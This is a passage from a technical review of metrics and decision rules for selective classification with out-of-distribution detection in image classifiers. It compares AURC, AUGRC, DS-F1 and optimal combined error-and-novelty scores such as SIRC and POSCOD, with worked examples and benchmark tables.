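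It also shows how much the results depend on the make-up of the pool. On CIFAR, Outlier Exposure was worse than MSP at finding ID errors. It still beat MSP overall because it was much better on some far-OOD images (its AUROC on house numbers was 96%, against 75% for MSP). The CIFAR pool contains 29,640 OOD images, 10,000 of them random noise, but the MSP classifier makes only about 1,020 errors on the 4,000 ID images. ID errors are therefore about 3% of the failures and noise about a third, a mix few users would choose.

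### Accuracy and ranking in AURC

As the five-image example showed, even a perfect ranking has an AURC above zero. If a share e of the pool consists of failures, a perfect score accepts none of them until coverage reaches 1 − e. After that, every newly accepted image is a failure. For a large pool, the area under this curve is

AURC of a perfect score = e + (1 − e) × ln(1 − e).

For MSP on Kim and colleagues' CIFAR pool, e is about 0.91 and the formula gives a minimum AURC of 0.697. The reported AURC is 0.773, so a better confidence score could lower it by at most 0.076. On their ImageNet pool, Deep Ensemble lowered AURC by 0.016, but it also raised accuracy from 81.1% to 84.3%, which lowers the minimum by 0.012. By this estimate, about three quarters of the gain came from making fewer errors and the rest from better ranking.

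Excess AURC subtracts the minimum AURC, which can change how large a difference looks. If the FD-Shifts test of CIFAR-100 against TinyImageNet used 10,000 images from each, the minimum for the transformer is about 0.169. Mahalanobis distance then has an excess of 0.053, which is 38% lower than the 0.086 for MSP. The raw figures in the table differ by only 13%.

But excess AURC still depends on accuracy. A score that ranks images at random has an excess AURC of about 0.05 if 5% of the classifier's predictions are wrong and about 0.22 if 25% are wrong, although the ranking is equally useless in both cases.

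*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) identifies a further problem: a few very confident errors can dominate AURC. Selective risk divides the number of accepted failures by the number of accepted images, so a failure at the top of the confidence ranking counts heavily while few images have been accepted. Among 1,000 images, a failure ranked first adds about 11 times as much to AURC as one ranked 500th.

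Their alternative, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), divides by all the images in the pool, accepted or not. The failure in first place then adds only twice as much as the one in 500th place. AUGRC is the share of all inputs that are accepted failures, averaged over all levels of coverage. It also splits exactly into a ranking part and an accuracy part:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)²

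Here AUROC is the failure-prediction AUROC, and every OOD image in a mixed pool counts as an error. The earlier example of five images has an accuracy of 0.6 and an AUROC of 5/6, so the ranking part is 0.04 and the accuracy part is 0.08, for an AUGRC of 0.12. Perfect ranking would lower the AUGRC to 0.08.

The two metrics can disagree about which classifier is better. Suppose two classifiers each label 20 images, and their errors fall at these places in the ranking:

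| Classifier | Places of the errors | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | Excess AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 19, 20 | 85% | 67% | 0.188 | 0.172 | 0.054 |
| B | 11, 12, 13, 14 | 80% | 63% | 0.108 | 0.082 | 0.080 |

Classifier A is more accurate than classifier B and has the better AUROC, but B has the better AURC and excess AURC because A's most confident answer is wrong. Of the three risk-coverage metrics, only AUGRC ranks A ahead.

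On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found that a dropout-based score had a better AURC than a DeepGamblers score despite lower accuracy and a worse ranking. The confident errors behind this were on ambiguous or wrongly labelled images, so AURC may exaggerate the effect of mistakes in the test labels. When they ranked 13 confidence scores by each metric, the top three changed on five of six datasets. Jaeger co-wrote the paper, so it also revises the 2022 recommendation to use AURC.

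The case for AUGRC is strong but does not cover every user. A cautious user who accepts only the top half of the ranking would get one error in ten answers from A and none from B, and would be right to choose B. AUGRC also still depends on the mix of images chosen for the test. Adding OOD images lowers the share of correct answers and raises the accuracy part of the formula, even if the classifier and the score stay the same.

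### Medical images

Bernhardt, Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, tested nine confidence scores on six medical datasets. None of the advanced methods consistently beat the simple maximum softmax probability (MSP), and better OOD detection did not necessarily mean better detection of errors. All the test images came from the same domain as the training images, so the result supports MSP only for detecting errors on in-distribution images.

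A newer benchmark, *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification under Realistic Distribution Shifts* (Steinmetz, Frouin and colleagues, 2026), includes changes in the images. Its main result, according to Kalita and Singh (2026) in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, is that no single score was best across settings. That fits the pattern in FD-Shifts, where the best score also changed with the kind of test.

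### Different winners for different shifts

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, looked for a pattern in these changes. They compared 22 scores on convolutional networks (VGG-13) trained from scratch and on fine-tuned vision transformers. The training sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 grouped into its 20 broader categories, and TinyImageNet. They trained the convolutional networks with three different methods and ran each combination five times.

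They sorted the OOD sets into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the training set, measured using features from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. SVHN, for example, is in the middle group for CIFAR but in the far group for TinyImageNet. They then ranked the scores by AURC and AUGRC and identified those that were statistically tied with the best.

| Test | Leading scores, VGG-13 | Leading scores, vision transformer |
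|---|---|---|
| ID errors | MSP, GEN | MSP, GEN |
| Near-OOD | energy, Max-Logit | no consistent leader |
| Middle | CTM, fDBD, energy | reconstruction error |
| Far-OOD | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | ViM, Residual |

GEN, like MSP, uses only the softmax probabilities. Most of the leaders in the last two rows use the network's features. CTM compares these features with class averages, fDBD with the boundaries between classes, and NNGuide with nearby training images. Reconstruction error and Residual measure how poorly the main patterns in the training features describe the new image.

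Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier agree with FD-Shifts that softmax scores are best for detecting ID errors, but they find feature-based scores more useful for new classes than FD-Shifts does. They also compare OOD images only with correctly classified ID images, so their tests do not show which score would work best on a realistic mixture.

A user cannot know in advance which row of the table will apply. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier therefore tried to predict which scores would work well using only the trained network, by measuring how tightly and evenly its features cluster by class. They fitted the predictor on VGG-13 networks and tested it on ResNet-18 networks, where it shortlisted about eight of the 22 scores for each network. The average AUGRC gap between the best shortlisted score and the best of all 22 was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for CTM alone, the strongest fixed choice.

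Part of that gain comes from having eight attempts. Compared with random shortlists of the same size, the reduction was 36% for both near-OOD images and the middle group, and 65% for far-OOD images. On ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers, the shortlists were about as good as random ones. Users also still have to choose one score from the shortlist.

### Whether one ranking can serve both failures

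Critics object that no single score can give the best ranking for both kinds of failure. The two ideal rules in the previous section depend on different quantities, and in the benchmarks, different methods perform best on ID errors and on new classes.

Defenders can reply that a single test does not require a single source of information. The best ranking for a pool orders answers by their probability of being correct. That probability is one number, but a proof shows that the best rule needs two quantities, so methods such as SIRC merge two scores into one. A pooled test can grade the merged score in the same way as MSP. On this reading, the objection applies to MSP rather than to the test.

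However, the best ranking depends on the OOD share. In the earlier example with two classes centred at −1.5 and 1.5, compare an image at 0, midway between the classes, with one at 3.5, which clearly belongs to one class if it is ID. If 20% of inputs are OOD, the classifier's answer is correct with probability 0.46 at 0 and 0.68 at 3.5, so the second image should rank higher. If 75% are OOD, the probabilities are 0.23 and 0.15, and the order reverses. A benchmark with one fixed OOD share may therefore favour a score that ranks images in the wrong order for a user with a different share.

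Defenders can also point out that extra signals often fail to improve on MSP. In one run with a ten-class classifier in *ShiftGuard* (2026), adding a feature-distance score to the confidence scores made error detection worse. Kalita and Singh tested whether a prediction stays the same after small changes to the image, such as a slight rotation. On unaltered images, this consistency score was worse than MSP for every type of model and took 8 to 15 times as much computation. A small change can flip the label only if the top two logits are close, and MSP already reflects that gap.

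These results mostly concern ID errors, where MSP is strongest. Kalita and Singh found that consistency did help when something had distorted the network's confidence. Its AUROC for separating normal images from images altered to fool the classifier was 83%, compared with 37% for MSP. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, likewise find that most feature-based signals duplicate MSP, but describe one that detects cases MSP misses.

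## The case for combining an error score and a novelty score

The error rule and the novelty rule can disagree about an image, but a system has to make one decision. In *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023) prove that the best decision depends on a weighted sum of the chance of error and the degree of novelty. Their proof assumes that the true probabilities are available, but in practice a system has to estimate them, which is much harder for novelty than for error.

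### The optimal rule

The rule comes from comparing the expected cost of accepting an image with the expected cost of declining it. Suppose that an accepted ID image costs 1 if its label is wrong and nothing if it is right. There are three other costs:

- ε1 is the cost of declining an ID image.
- ε2 is the cost of accepting an OOD image.
- ε3 is the cost of declining an OOD image, which might be zero or the price of a reviewer's time.

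Let r(x) be the chance that the classifier's label for image x is wrong if x is ID. Let p_I(x) and p_O(x) be the densities of such images among ID and OOD images, and let g(x) = p_O(x) / p_I(x). A high g means that the image is more typical of OOD images. With an OOD share of π, the expected costs are proportional to

accept: (1 − π) p_I(x) r(x) + π p_O(x) ε2

decline: (1 − π) p_I(x) ε1 + π p_O(x) ε3

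Accepting is cheaper when the first line is smaller than the second. Moving the OOD terms to one side and dividing by (1 − π) p_I(x) gives the rule: accept x if

r(x) + (ε2 − ε3) × π/(1 − π) × g(x) < ε1.

For example, take r = 0.1, π = 0.2, ε2 − ε3 = 1 and ε1 = 0.2. The weight on g is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If g = 0.1, the sum is 0.1 + 0.025 = 0.125, so the system should accept the image. If g = 0.5, the sum is 0.1 + 0.125 = 0.225, so it should decline. The decision changes even though the chance of a labelling error on an ID image is the same in both cases. The break-even point is g = 0.4.

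Without OOD images, π is 0 and the rule reduces to the error rule. OOD images do not change which label the classifier should give, because accepting an OOD image incurs a loss of ε2 whatever label the classifier gives it. The best classifier for ID images is therefore still the best, and only the decision to accept or decline changes.

### Why no fixed score is best everywhere

The weight on g depends on the costs and the OOD share, which vary between users. In the previous section, changing the OOD share alone reversed the order of the hard-to-label image at 0 (r = 0.50, g = 0.39) and the more novel one at 3.5 (r near 0, g = 1.85). The table adds the effect of costs. The image with the lower sum is safer to accept.

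| OOD share | ε2 − ε3 | Weight on g | Sum at 0 | Sum at 3.5 | Safer image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 3.5 |
| 20% | 2 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0 |
| 33% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0 |
| 75% | 1 | 3.00 | 1.66 | 5.56 | 0 |

Doubling the extra penalty for accepting an OOD image reverses the order, just as raising the OOD share from 20% to 33% does. A score with a fixed weight will therefore be wrong for some users, even if it estimates r and g perfectly.

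The single pooled test corresponds to one special case. If every accepted failure costs 1 and declining any image costs c, the rule simplifies to accepting an image when its label is correct with a probability above 1 − c. That probability is

(1 − r) / (1 + g × π/(1 − π)).

In that case, a single ranking works for every value of c, as defenders of the pooled test maintain, but computing it still requires both r and g. That ranking is also wrong for a hospital that considers it worse to confidently diagnose an unknown disease as a known one than to mistake one known disease for another.

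### Limits in place of costs

Costs are hard to state when they have different units, such as a reviewer's time and a missed diagnosis. Franc, Prusa and Paplham therefore also let the user set a minimum true positive rate (TPR), the share of ID images the system accepts, and a maximum false positive rate (FPR), the share of OOD images it accepts. The best rule within these limits has the lowest selective risk, which here means the error rate on accepted ID images. Accepted OOD images do not count towards selective risk because the FPR limit already restricts them.

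The best rule again accepts an image when r + μg is below a threshold, where the limits determine the weight μ. An exchange argument proves this. Suppose a rule accepts image A and declines image B, although A has a higher r and at least as high a g. Declining some images like A and accepting enough images like B to keep the TPR unchanged would lower the selective risk without raising the FPR, so the rule can't be the best. A similar argument with three images shows that, on a graph of r against g, a straight line must separate the accepted images from the declined ones. DS-F1 and DS-AURC instead use a separate threshold for each score.

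Selective risk at fixed TPR and FPR can also serve as a metric. A method fails this test if none of its rules meets both limits, so users need to choose achievable limits. Neither limit depends on π. Another version replaces the FPR limit with a minimum precision, where precision is the share of accepted images that are ID and depends on π.

### An example with known distributions

Franc, Prusa and Paplham illustrate the conflict with made-up inputs that are single numbers. Three classes follow normal distributions centred at −1, 1 and 3, and a quarter of all inputs are OOD. The paper gives 3 as the centre of the OOD inputs, but the reported results fit a centre of 2, between two classes. If the centre is 2, inputs at 0 and 2 are both hard to label (error score r = 0.51 and 0.43), but only the input at 2 is novel (novelty score g = 5.2, compared with nearly 0 for the other).

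All four methods use the same ideal classifier and the true values of r and g. Method A uses only g, method B uses r + 0.2g, and method C uses only r. Method D has a weight that can be set to suit the limits on TPR and FPR. In the table, TPR must be at least 70% and FPR at most 20%.

| Method | Score | Selective risk | AUROC, ID against OOD | OSCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | g | 0.157 | 88% | 0.82 |
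| B | r + 0.2g | 0.143 | 86% | 0.83 |
| C | r | cannot meet the limits | 76% | 0.86 |
| D | r + μg | 0.133 | 88% | 0.86 |

OSCR, the open-set classification rate, is the area under a curve that plots accuracy on ID inputs against FPR. Franc, Prusa and Paplham calculate accuracy only over accepted ID inputs, so their version does not penalise a method for declining many ID inputs. Other researchers usually divide by all ID inputs, which does penalise this.

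AUROC ranks method A above method C, and OSCR ranks C above A, but neither method is a good choice here. Method A accepts inputs near 0, where either label is almost equally likely. Method C rejects so many hard ID inputs that it can accept only 58% of ID inputs at an FPR of 20%. Method D has the lowest selective risk because it can balance the error and novelty scores. Replacing the FPR limit with a minimum precision of 90% allows an FPR of up to 23%, which lowers D's risk to 0.129.

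D's AUROC equals A's and its OSCR equals C's, but these two figures are less informative because D can change its weight from point to point along a curve. A deployed system would have to choose one weight, and might not match both figures.

### Results on OpenOOD

Franc, Prusa and Paplham then ran tests on real images, using data and scoring methods from OpenOOD. They combined MSP with either KNN or ViM. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 as the ID set and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, with selective risk at a TPR of 80%.

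| Score | Selective risk | AUROC | OSCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.00676 | 87.1% | 0.977 |
| KNN | 0.00665 | 89.6% | 0.974 |
| ViM | 0.01232 | 87.2% | 0.972 |
| KNN + MSP | 0.00652 | 89.6% | 0.977 |
| ViM + MSP | 0.00676 | 87.9% | 0.977 |

Among the single scores, KNN has the best AUROC and MSP the best OSCR. A different score ranked first on each metric in all six of the paper's tests, three with CIFAR-10 and three with MNIST as the ID set. The most extreme case was MNIST against CIFAR-10, where ViM had the best OSCR and the worst AUROC of the single scores. This supports the claim that neither metric is enough by itself.

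The selective risks are much weaker evidence for combining scores. Franc, Prusa and Paplham set the FPR limit in each test at the highest value that any method reached, so every method met it and the limit had no effect. The risk then depended only on which ID images a score accepted. The risks therefore barely change between OOD sets. MSP's risk is 0.00676 and the KNN and MSP pair's is 0.00652 whether the OOD images come from CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet or MNIST.

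In theory, r alone should be the best score when there is no effective limit on OOD images. If MSP is an imperfect estimate of r, KNN can still help, but by finding ID errors rather than by rejecting OOD images. The gain is also tiny, since the difference between 0.00676 and 0.00652 is about two mistakes among more than 7,000 accepted images.

A combination with an adjustable weight also has a built-in advantage, because researchers can set the weight so that only one score counts. If they choose the weight on the test images, the pair can't do worse than the better of its two scores. The paper describes no separate set of images for choosing the weight. The ViM and MSP pair has the same selective risk as MSP alone, as it would if the chosen weight on ViM were zero. A stricter FPR limit and a weight chosen on separate images would give a more useful test.

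### SIRC

Xia and Bouganis had already proposed a practical way to combine two scores in 2022. They named the task SCOD, selective classification in the presence of OOD data, and their method SIRC, the softmax information retaining combination. Its formula is

SIRC = −(1 − MSP) × (1 + exp(−b(S − a))),

where S is a second score that tends to be lower for OOD images, and a higher SIRC means more confidence. Xia and Bouganis used two versions of S. One is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the image's features. The other is the negative of Residual, one of the feature-based scores described earlier.

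The first factor is the estimated chance of error, and the second increases it when S is unusually low. Two constants, a and b, control this adjustment. By default, a is three standard deviations below the mean of S on ID images, and b is one divided by the standard deviation. The second factor is then only 1.05 for an image with an average S, but 2 at three standard deviations below the mean and 8.4 at five. An image with an MSP of 0.99 and a second factor of 8.4 ranks the same as an image with an average S and an MSP of 0.92.

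This design leaves MSP's ranking of ordinary images almost intact, so a weak second score barely harms error detection. Xia and Bouganis found that SIRC outperformed existing OOD detectors on the combined task. SIRC's weakness is that it multiplies its two terms, so an image with an MSP of exactly 1 gets 0, the highest possible score, however strange its features are. The optimal rule adds the two quantities, so a large enough g can outweigh any MSP.

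### Plug-in estimators

In *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024) independently derived a rule of the same form. Their version limits the total share of images the system may decline. A plug-in estimator replaces the unknown r and g in the optimal rule with estimates, and they prove that the extra loss from using estimates shrinks as the estimates improve.

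*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, explains why MSP alone can fail completely. Suppose there are three known classes and one unknown class. For one image, the true probability is 0.3 for each known class and 0.1 for the unknown class. For another, it is 0.05 for each known class and 0.85 for the unknown class. A classifier trained only on the known classes gives each of them a probability of one third for both images. MSP is therefore the same for both, although the second image is much more likely to belong to the unknown class.

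The simpler of their two estimators uses 1 − MSP for r and an existing OOD score for g. They compared it with SIRC on a ResNet-101 classifier for ImageNet, giving both methods the same second scores. Half the test images were OOD, and an accepted OOD image counted three times as much as an accepted ID error. The table gives the area under the curve of this joint risk against the share of images declined, where lower is better.

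| Rule | Second score | Places | CelebA | Textures | OpenImages-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | none | 0.227 | 0.241 | 0.220 | 0.203 |
| SIRC | L1 norm | 0.222 | 0.248 | 0.226 | 0.200 |
| Plug-in | L1 norm | 0.261 | 0.337 | 0.270 | 0.222 |
| SIRC | Residual | 0.211 | 0.178 | 0.219 | 0.201 |
| Plug-in | Residual | 0.191 | 0.145 | 0.252 | 0.215 |

With Residual, the plug-in rule beat SIRC on five of the eight OOD sets in the full comparison, including Places and CelebA. With the L1 norm, the plug-in rule was worse than MSP on all eight, while SIRC stayed close to MSP. The sum is optimal only with the true r and g, and a poor estimate of g can make it perform worse than SIRC.

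Part of the problem is that a sum depends on the size of each score as well as its rank, so a score can rank images perfectly by novelty and still be a poor substitute for g. The same applies to substitutes for r. If an overconfident network halves every value of 1 − MSP, the rule behaves as if the weight on g and the threshold had both doubled. Hendrycks and Gimpel's finding that MSP is a poor estimate of the probability of being correct therefore matters more here than when MSP is the only score.

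The second estimator learns g from examples. It trains the network to tell ID images from a "wild" collection, an unlabelled mixture of ID and OOD images such as a deployed system might record. Narasimhan and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-100 as the ID set. When the OOD part of the collection came from the same source as the test images, this estimator gave the best result on five of six OOD sets, even though only 10% of the collection was OOD. Results were uneven when the sources differed. For example, after training with OpenImages, the estimator scored 0.315 on SVHN, worse than plain MSP (0.307) and far worse than the simpler plug-in with Residual (0.205).

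### Learning from ID data alone

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, prove that no algorithm can learn the optimal rule from ID data alone, in the probably approximately correct (PAC) sense, if it has at least two different acceptance rules to choose from. PAC learning requires that, given enough training data, the algorithm gets as close as desired to the best rule, with as high a probability as desired, for every possible pair of ID and OOD distributions.

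Suppose someone trains a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks for use in two places, and the OOD images are apples in one place and foxes in the other. The best rule for the place with foxes has to reject fox-like dogs more readily. But the training images are the same for both places, so an algorithm that uses only those images has no basis for producing different rules. The formal proof shows that an algorithm for SCOD would also solve a version of OOD detection that Fang and colleagues proved unlearnable in 2022.

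Franc and colleagues conclude that attempts to solve SCOD from ID data alone, without assumptions about the distributions, are futile. KNN, for example, does make an assumption, namely that OOD images have features far from those of the training images, and it can work well where that is true. The theorem means that ID data cannot show whether that assumption will hold in a new setting.

The optimal rule in the 2024 paper has an explicit weight. The user chooses a minimum TPR and a number α between 0 and 1, and the rule minimises (1 − α) × selective risk + α × FPR, where selective risk again covers only ID images. The best score is

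r(x) + α × TPR_min / (1 − α) × g(x).

With α = 0.5 and a minimum TPR of 90%, the weight on g is 0.9. The formula does not contain π, which Franc and colleagues consider an advantage. But a user still needs some idea of π to choose α sensibly, because accepting 10% of OOD images matters far more if they arrive every minute than once a year.

### POSCOD

To estimate g, Franc and colleagues propose POSCOD, which also learns from an unlabelled mixture. A second classifier learns to distinguish labelled ID images from the mixture, which gives an estimate of how many times as common an image is in the mixture as among ID images. If half the mixture is OOD, this ratio equals 0.5g + 0.5, so a ratio of 3 means g = 5. The ratio can't fall below 0.5 here, because half the mixture is ID images. POSCOD builds such a lower limit into the second classifier and estimates the OOD share of the mixture from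 it.

The table shows results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with α = 0.5. Each figure is the area under the curve of combined risk against TPR, as a percentage, so lower is better.

| Rule | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | 17.47 | 13.59 | 9.35 | 12.15 | 11.05 |
| SIRC, MSP and GradNorm | 16.99 | 12.96 | 7.70 | 10.24 | 9.80 |
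| Sum, MSP and ReAct | 17.85 | 13.37 | 6.76 | 8.62 | 8.77 |
| POSCOD's g alone | 14.25 | 16.67 | 12.70 | 13.19 | 15.65 |
| SIRC, MSP and POSCOD's g | 14.27 | 12.67 | 8.02 | 10.50 | 9.75 |
| Sum, MSP and POSCOD's g | 6.37 | 7.44 | 4.16 | 4.38 | 6.48 |

The last row is the strongest evidence for the optimal rule. On SSB-hard, the sum of the two estimates scores 6.37, less than half the score of either estimate alone. The sum loses this advantage when existing OOD scores replace POSCOD's g, and SIRC then does better on SSB-hard and NINCO.

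POSCOD has a large advantage over the other methods because it trains on OOD images from the same datasets as the test images. Half of each of the five OOD sets was available for training and the other half for testing. The comparison shows how much a user could gain from having a representative sample of the OOD images they will encounter, but not whether POSCOD would do as well on a kind of OOD image missing from the training mixture.

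SIRC's poor results with a learned g also come more from its default constants than from its formula. In a separate test, Franc and colleagues learned g from clean OOD images and compared the default settings with the best ones, chosen on the test set. The best settings lowered SIRC's figure on SSB-hard from 13.24 to 6.59, compared with 5.88 for the best sum. On NINCO, SIRC with its best settings scored 6.61, slightly better than the sum's 6.67. This is consistent with the theorem because the experiment uses estimates of r and g. SIRC also did better than the sum on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 with POSCOD's g and the default settings, scoring 12.36 against 13.13.

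### Correct predictions against wrong ones

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, divide inputs only into those the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong, whether the images are ID or OOD. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about choosing between two hypotheses, implies that the best score is the likelihood ratio p_c(x) / p_w(x), where p_c is the density of correctly classified inputs and p_w that of wrongly classified ones. A threshold on this ratio accepts the fewest wrong predictions of any rule that declines the same share of correct ones.

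This result agrees with the earlier rule. If p_w includes OOD images, the ratio is proportional to

(1 − r) / (r + g × π/(1 − π)),

which ranks images in the same order as the probability of a correct label. Heng and Soh have therefore found a different route to the special case in which all accepted failures cost the same. The OOD share still affects the ranking, because it determines how much of p_w consists of OOD images.

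Heng and Soh use two scores based on distances between image features. Δ-MDS fits one set of Gaussian distributions to the features of training images that the classifier labels correctly and another to the features of those it mislabels, then compares an image's Mahalanobis distances to the two sets. Δ-KNN instead compares the image's distances to its nearest neighbours in each group of training images. Heng and Soh also add either score to RLog, the gap between the two largest logits. Their tests focus on known classes with a changed appearance, such as sketches and corrupted photographs, but also include new classes.

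The table gives average AURC, multiplied by 100, for EVA, a large image classifier. The first column of results covers ImageNet and three changed versions of it. The second covers ImageNet mixed with four sets of new classes, whose images count as failures.

| Score | Known classes | With new classes |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 5.43 | 8.20 |
| MDS | 5.60 | 6.60 |
| RLog | 4.11 | 6.80 |
| Δ-MDS | 4.18 | 5.70 |
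| Δ-MDS + RLog | 3.86 | 5.75 |

Comparing correct and wrong predictions clearly improves MDS in both columns. But on known classes, RLog alone gives most of the gain over MSP. With a ResNet-50, Δ-MDS was worse than MSP (21.1 against 16.5), and adding RLog made it only slightly better than RLog alone (15.8 against 16.2).

The comparison with SIRC needs caution because the implementation may differ from the formula. On ordinary ImageNet images with a ResNet-50, Heng and Soh report an AURC of 18.9 for SIRC, about twice MSP's 9.67. But with the settings they describe, SIRC multiplies the estimated chance of error by a factor between 1 and 2 for any image whose second score is within three standard deviations of the ID mean. Such small adjustments are unlikely to double the AURC.

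The learnability result also applies to Heng and Soh's method. They estimate p_w from the classifier's mistakes on ID training images, so the data contain no information about the new classes that will appear in use. Those mistakes may also be scarce, and a network that fits its training set perfectly makes none. With CLIP, cutting the labelled images to 1% raised the AURC of Δ-MDS with RLog on ImageNet from 4.13 to 10.5, which is worse than MSP's 9.08. The AURC of Δ-KNN with RLog rose only from 3.98 to 4.58.

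## The case for two scores with two thresholds

The optimal rule in the previous section adds an error score to a novelty score and applies one threshold to the sum. Li and colleagues instead keep the scores separate and accept an image only if its novelty score passes one threshold and its error score passes another. They argue that researchers in OOD detection and failure prediction have each built good tools for one kind of failure, and that a system with one score and one threshold can't take full advantage of both.

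Li and colleagues' motivating example is CutMix, which improves OOD detection but worsens failure prediction compared with standard training. On the joint metric DS-F1, they report 0.565 for the standard network and 0.539 for the CutMix network, which favours standard training.

*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* uses "double-score" for a weighted sum of two scores, while Li and colleagues use "double scoring" to mean two separate thresholds.

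### The acceptance rule and DS-F1

Let s_OOD(x) be a score that is higher when image x is more likely to be ID, and s_ID(x) a score that is higher when the label is more likely to be correct. With thresholds τ_OOD and τ_ID, the accepted set is

A = {x : s_OOD(x) ≥ τ_OOD and s_ID(x) ≥ τ_ID}.

Li and colleagues describe this as asking first whether the image is ID and then, if it is, whether its label can be trusted. The order doesn't affect which images pass, but the threshold an image fails gives some indication of what is wrong with it. This could help a system that sends new classes to one team and hard cases to another. DS-F1 and DS-AURC don't measure this benefit, because they depend only on which images the system accepts.

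Three counts describe the result:

- True accepts (TA) are accepted ID images with the correct label.
- False accepts (FA) are accepted images that are OOD or mislabelled.
- False rejects (FR) are all the ID images that are not true accepts.

The last count, FR, includes every misclassified ID image, even one the system rightly rejects. If the system accepts such an image, the image counts as both a false accept and a false reject. With this double counting, TA + FA is the number of accepted images, |A|, and TA + FR is the number of ID images, N.

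Precision is TA / |A| and recall is TA / N, so the F1 formula given earlier becomes

F1 = 2 × TA / (|A| + N).

DS-F1 is the highest F1 over all pairs of thresholds. It can't be lower than the best F1 of either score alone, because a low enough threshold on one score lets every input through, so only the other score affects the result.

A perfect rule accepts every ID image that the classifier labels correctly and nothing else. If the classifier's accuracy is a, the formula gives this rule a DS-F1 of 2a / (1 + a). The CIFAR-100 network that Li and colleagues use has an accuracy of 77.32%, so its highest possible DS-F1 is 87.2%.

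Second, the thresholds that maximize F1 are lenient. Accepting k more images, of which m have correct labels, adds 2m to the numerator of F1 and k to the denominator, so F1 rises whenever m/k is greater than half the current F1. At an F1 of 67%, accepting an extra group of images raises F1 even if only 34% of them have correct labels, though a hospital would probably want a much stricter rule.

### A worked example

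The example below has eight images. The classifier labels four ID images correctly and two incorrectly, and the other two images are OOD.

| Image | ID score | OOD score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Correct 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Correct 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Correct 4 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Mislabelled 1 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Mislabelled 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| OOD 1 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| OOD 2 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

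Each score would have an AUROC of 100% in its usual test, because every correctly labelled image has a higher ID score than both mislabelled ones, and every ID image has a higher OOD score than both OOD images. But each is poor at the other score's task. The highest ID score belongs to an OOD image, and a mislabelled image has a higher OOD score than two of the correctly labelled ones.

| Best rule | Accepted | TA | FA | FR | F1 |
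|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID score ≥ 0.6 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8/12 = 0.667 |
| OOD score ≥ 0.7 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 8/11 = 0.727 |
| Both thresholds | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 8/10 = 0.800 |

If the system uses only the ID score, it can't exclude the two OOD images without also rejecting correctly labelled ones. If it uses only the OOD score, it accepts the first mislabelled image. With both thresholds, it accepts exactly the four correctly labelled images. Its F1 of 0.8 is the highest possible for a classifier that labels four of six ID images correctly.

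### DS-AURC

DS-F1 describes one setting, whereas DS-AURC covers the whole range from strict to lenient. Coverage here is the share of ID images that the system accepts, whether or not their labels are correct. It is the same quantity as the true positive rate (TPR) in the previous section. Selective risk counts accepted OOD images as failures:

risk = (accepted mislabelled ID images + accepted OOD images) / all accepted images.

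Lowering the threshold on a single score traces one curve of risk against coverage, but with two scores, many pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage with different risks. DS-AURC is the area under the curve of the lowest risk at each coverage. Li and colleagues describe it as an optimistic bound on performance.

The next table gives the lowest risk at each coverage for the eight images.

| ID images accepted | ID score alone | OOD score alone | Both |
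|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | 0.50 | not possible | 0 |
| 2 of 6 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 of 6 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 4 of 6 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 5 of 6 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 6 of 6 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Take the third row. To accept three ID images by the ID score alone, the system must also accept both OOD images, which have higher ID scores than the third correct image. Its risk is 2/5. The OOD score alone admits two correct images and then a mislabelled one, for a risk of 1/3. Thresholds of 0.7 on both scores admit three correct images and no failures. (The OOD score can't admit just one image because two are tied at 0.90.)

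The last column averages 0.089, compared with 0.444 for the ID score alone. The OOD score averages 0.186 if the missing entry counts as zero. No rule could do better than 0.089 with this classifier, since the last two rows require the system to accept its mistakes.

The advantage of measuring coverage on ID images alone, instead of counting all accepted images, is that a perfect rule never has to accept an OOD image. The minimum DS-AURC therefore depends only on the classifier's error rate e. For the CIFAR-100 network, the earlier formula for a perfect score gives a minimum of about 0.028. The minimum AURC was 0.697 in Kim and colleagues' pool, where full coverage meant accepting every OOD image. However, the risk still depends on the OOD share, so doubling the number of OOD images raises the DS-AURC of any rule that accepts some of them.

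### How the algorithms search

Trying every possible pair of thresholds would be slow on a large test set, so Li and colleagues use a grid. The procedure for DS-F1 is:

1. Compute both scores for every image.
2. Take T quantiles of each score as candidate thresholds. With T = 100, these are roughly the percentiles.
3. For each of the T × T pairs, find the accepted images and calculate F1, which is 0 if there are none.
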